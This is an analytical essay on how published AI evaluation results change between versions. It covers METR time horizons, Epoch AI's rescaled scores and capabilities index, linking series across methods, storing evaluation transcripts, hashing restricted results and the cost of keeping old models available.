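A model's published time horizon can change from one vintage to the next. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and then fell by 8%. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so changes of this size are not evidence that the first estimate was poor. The horizon of GPT-5 ended 48% above its first published value.

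Comparing one model's figure from one column with another model's figure from a different column causes problems. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and 109 days later Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If the horizon grew by a factor of r in that time, the implied doubling time is 109 ÷ log₂ r days.

| Figures used | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both first releases | 137 | 289 | 2.1 times | 101 days |
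| Both January | 214 | 320 | 1.5 times | 188 days |
| Both March | 203 | 293 | 1.4 times | 206 days |
| GPT-5 first release, Opus 4.5 January | 137 | 320 | 2.3 times | 89 days |

The last row implies faster growth than any single vintage does, because part of the apparent growth comes from the change of method. Two models are far too few to estimate a trend, but the arithmetic is the same with twenty.

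Comparing figures from different versions can even make an improvement look like a decline. In its January announcement, METR gave GPT-5 a version 1.1 time horizon of 214 minutes but had only a version 1.0 figure, 173 minutes, for the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A reader who used the older figure for comparison would have concluded that OpenAI's newer model was 19% worse, although it was better than GPT-5 under both versions. METR added the missing estimate five days later.

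### Linking two series

A chart that covers several years usually has to combine old and new methods. Bridging runs make this possible by giving some models a value in both series. The simplest way to link the series is to divide a bridged model's new value by its old one and multiply all the other old values by the result. Suppose model A scores 20 by the old method and 30 by the new one. The linking factor is 1.5, so model B's old score of 40 becomes 60. This estimate is right only if the new method would have raised B's score in the same proportion as A's.

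METR's January update shows that using one factor to convert every model's result between versions can be badly wrong. If the factor is calculated from Opus 4.5 alone, it is 1.11, which converts GPT-5's version 1.0 time horizon from 138 minutes to 153, but METR measured 214 in the update. Averaging over more models does not solve the problem. The geometric mean of the factors for the seven models compared earlier is 0.96, which would lower every old value, although five of the seven rose.

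A more flexible link lets the factor depend on the old value. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the same seven pairs gives approximately:

new = 0.35 × old^1.26.

An exponent above 1 means that the new suite gives weak models shorter horizons, and strong models longer ones, than the old suite did. The table compares the two links with METR's measurements, in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Single factor | Fitted line | Version 1.1, measured |
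|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 54 | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 133 | 173 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 278 | 439 | 320 |

The line fits the first three models more closely but is 37% too high for Opus 4.5, even though the fit included that model. The error could be larger for a stronger model outside the range of the data.

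Without a bridging run, a model's horizon on the new version can only be estimated as a range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a version 1.0 horizon of 122 minutes, and METR's January table gives no version 1.1 value. For the four strongest bridged models (Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5), the version 1.1 horizon is 1.11 to 1.55 times the version 1.0 horizon, which would put Sonnet 4.5 between about 135 and 190 minutes. This range may be too narrow, because the change of software alone raised Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks by 34% and lowered Opus 4.5's by 7%. An estimate of this kind belongs in an analysis and not in the record, because nobody measured it.

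METR's trend since 2019 uses version 1.0 values for the earliest models, which amounts to using a linking factor of 1. If GPT-3.5 and its predecessors would have scored lower under version 1.1, as both early versions of GPT-4 did, the long-run trend is somewhat steeper than METR estimates.

Bridging runs need to include weak, middling and strong models, because the effect of a new method can change with a model's ability. They also need to repeat the old method, to show how much results vary when nothing has changed. In METR's tests, changing the software made little difference on the new tasks, but METR did not run the stronger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in both systems on those tasks, so this may not hold for the models people care about most.

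### Epoch AI's rescaled scores

Epoch AI re-estimates past results routinely, because it recalculates its whole Capabilities Index as data arrive. One of the inputs, FrontierMath, turned out to have many faults. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for the harder Tier 4. It therefore rescales the old scores so that the highest score a model could have achieved counts as 100%:

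adjusted score = original score ÷ (1 − error rate).

Rescaling changes an original score of 30% on Tier 4 to 50%. If Epoch AI has tested a model on both versions, the index uses only the version 2 score. A model tested only on version 1 keeps its rescaled score.

The rescaling assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem. If two models each score 30% on ten problems, four of them faulty, both get an adjusted score of 50%. That is right for a model that solved three of the six sound problems. It is too high for a model that solved two sound problems, or 33%, and matched the scorer's wrong answer on a faulty one.

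An evaluator who has the result for every question can avoid this error by dropping the faulty problems and recounting. If only the total survives, rescaling it is a reasonable substitute, but it is less reliable than testing the model on the repaired set. Epoch AI is therefore right to prefer version 2 where it can.

Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. That suits an index of what models can do at their best. A revision record should store the score for each setting separately and calculate the maximum later, because a higher maximum could come from a new setting or a repaired task.

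### An index whose past moves

The Capabilities Index can change for an old model that nobody has tested again. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI predicts the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α as:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the capability of every other model that took it.

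The equation also leaves the scale undetermined. The predicted score is 73% with C = 2, D = 1 and α = 1, but also with C = 12, D = 11 and α = 1, or with C = 4, D = 2 and α = 0.5. Two separate fits can therefore predict the same scores while giving every model a different capability value. To prevent this, the paper fixes the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

The published index appears to use two models instead. In one edition, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no interval for either. Fixing these two scores makes editions comparable, but revising the estimate for either model then shifts the other models' scores. Suppose the underlying estimates are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.6 for o1 and 2.0 for GPT-5. o1 then scores 142 on the index. If new tests raise GPT-5's estimate to 2.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 and o1 falls to 140.9, although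 o1's estimate has not changed.

The actual shifts have been small. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for the first GPT-4 and 142.3 for o1, while the edition with the two fixed models gives 126.2 and 142.7, each 0.4 points higher. That difference is about ten days of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and it is much smaller than the 90% interval for GPT-4, which is more than nine points wide.

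Mixing scores from two different indices is far worse than mixing scores from two editions of one index. Donahue applied Epoch AI's general method to scores that developers had reported themselves, and used a different benchmark to fix the scale. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index and 167.6 on Donahue's, while Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and 177.0. The difference between the models is 5 points on Epoch AI's index and 9.4 on Donahue's. Taking Opus 4.5's score from Epoch AI and Opus 4.6's from Donahue would give a difference of 27 points, which is nearly two years of progress at the pace measured on Epoch AI's index, for models released 73 days apart.

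An index value needs its edition date and the list of benchmarks used to calculate it. Epoch AI generates its public list from the same settings that produce the current index, so the list always matches the latest edition. Someone with an older value needs the benchmark list and scores from that edition.

### What stored runs can settle

Evaluators can produce some revisions without access to the model. What they need to have kept depends on the change.

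| Change | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve, or drop leaked tasks | The score of every run on every task |
| Apply a lower token cap | The number of tokens used at each success |
| Change how cheating counts | The transcripts, or a label on each run with cheating |
| Repair a scoring script | The transcripts and any files the model produced |
| Rewrite a task, raise the token budget or improve the scaffold | The model itself |

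Suppose a model passes five of eight runs on a task, and reviewers later find that it cheated in two of the five. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 63% if cheating counts as success. The evaluator can calculate all three figures from the stored runs. If it kept only "63%", it would have to test the model again to get the other two.

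METR needed only stored scores to make its March correction and, afterwards, to try alternative curves on 20 models. The correction raised the first GPT-4's horizon from 3.5 minutes to 4.0 but lowered the horizons of the strongest models. No linking factor could have converted the old values to the new ones, but METR didn't need one because it could refit every model. Gus Hamilton, who is outside METR, had fitted a curve from survival analysis, which treats a failure as a death, to METR's public data. METR included that type of curve in its comparison and found that it predicted held-out results about as well as METR's own.

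Stored runs cannot show what a model would have done with better elicitation. If an agent gave up after misreading an instruction, a reviewer can use the transcript to label the failure as spurious, but must have access to the model to test whether it would succeed with a clearer instruction.

The transcripts are still worth storing. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 27 billion tokens of a full AISI cyber evaluation take up about 110 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Repeating the runs would cost thousands of dollars, and would be impossible if the model were no longer available.

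### Tools that already exist

Much of the software for such a record is already in use. AISI's Inspect framework includes a viewer for the logs of individual runs. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes how Epoch AI uses this viewer to publish the prompt, answer and score for each question. Visitors have to pass a test that blocks bots, because published answers could otherwise end up in the training data of future models.

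Epoch AI also links every run internally to the exact revision of the code that produced it. The code it shared publicly in February 2025 could differ in minor ways from the code it ran, but Epoch AI planned to release the exact links.

METR's public data and code are on GitHub, which normally keeps earlier versions of every file. Readers may therefore be able to recover an old version of a result even where METR's log omits the values. Most of the tasks are private, however, so outsiders can refit the curves but cannot run most of the tests on another model.

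These tools do not yet provide a shared record, which would require a common schema, meaning an agreed list of field names and formats. Model names alone cause confusion. Donahue's table lists "GPT-5.1" with a release date of 19 November 2025, but Epoch AI dates GPT-5.1 to 13 November. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its page on 19 November, so the row almost certainly describes that model. A schema with one identifier for each checkpoint would have prevented the mix-up.

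A schema can also require too much information. If evaluators had to fill in every field before submitting a result, many would submit nothing, and the old results that most need preserving would never qualify. A better schema accepts incomplete entries but requires an explicit "not given" in each empty field. The one firm rule should be that nobody edits an entry after publication.

### Results that cannot be public

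If an evaluator gives dangerous details to an outside institution instead of publishing them, the public entry should name that institution. The same rule against overwriting should apply to the restricted copy, which should also have a log of who has read it.

Outsiders then have to trust that nobody alters the restricted copy. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, reduces the need for trust because any change to the file produces a different code. The evaluator publishes the hash on the day of the result. If the file becomes public years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. If the file contains only a score, an outsider could guess it by calculating the hash of every percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the hash prevents this.

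A hash cannot show that the original result was reported honestly or that the evaluator recorded every test. An independent institution with access to the files still has to check both.

### The cost of keeping old models

Bridging runs and better elicitation both require the old model, and keeping it running costs much more than storing it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, take up two terabytes and fit on a single disk. To run the model, the developer has to load those weights into at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, keeping one copy running all year would cost about $657,000, while running it for a week would cost $12,600.

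Developers could therefore store the weights of old models and make those models available again for a week or two each year, on dates they announce in advance. Evaluators would save up their new methods and tasks for those weeks. Developers would also have to keep the software that runs the models, and evaluators would need copies of their old scaffolds and test environments.

The main objection to storing old models is security. A stored model with dangerous capabilities remains a target for thieves, and evaluators often need a version without safeguards. These risks are a reason to keep fewer models, under the same protection as current ones. A small set, such as one weak, one middling and one strong model from each generation, would be enough for most bridging runs.

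Open-weight models are a useful addition because any institute can keep its own copy. They cannot fully replace the closed models, because a new method may affect the stronger closed models differently.

A developer that will not keep an old model can at least give notice before retiring it. METR has version 1.1 horizons for o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 only because it tested them before they were retired.
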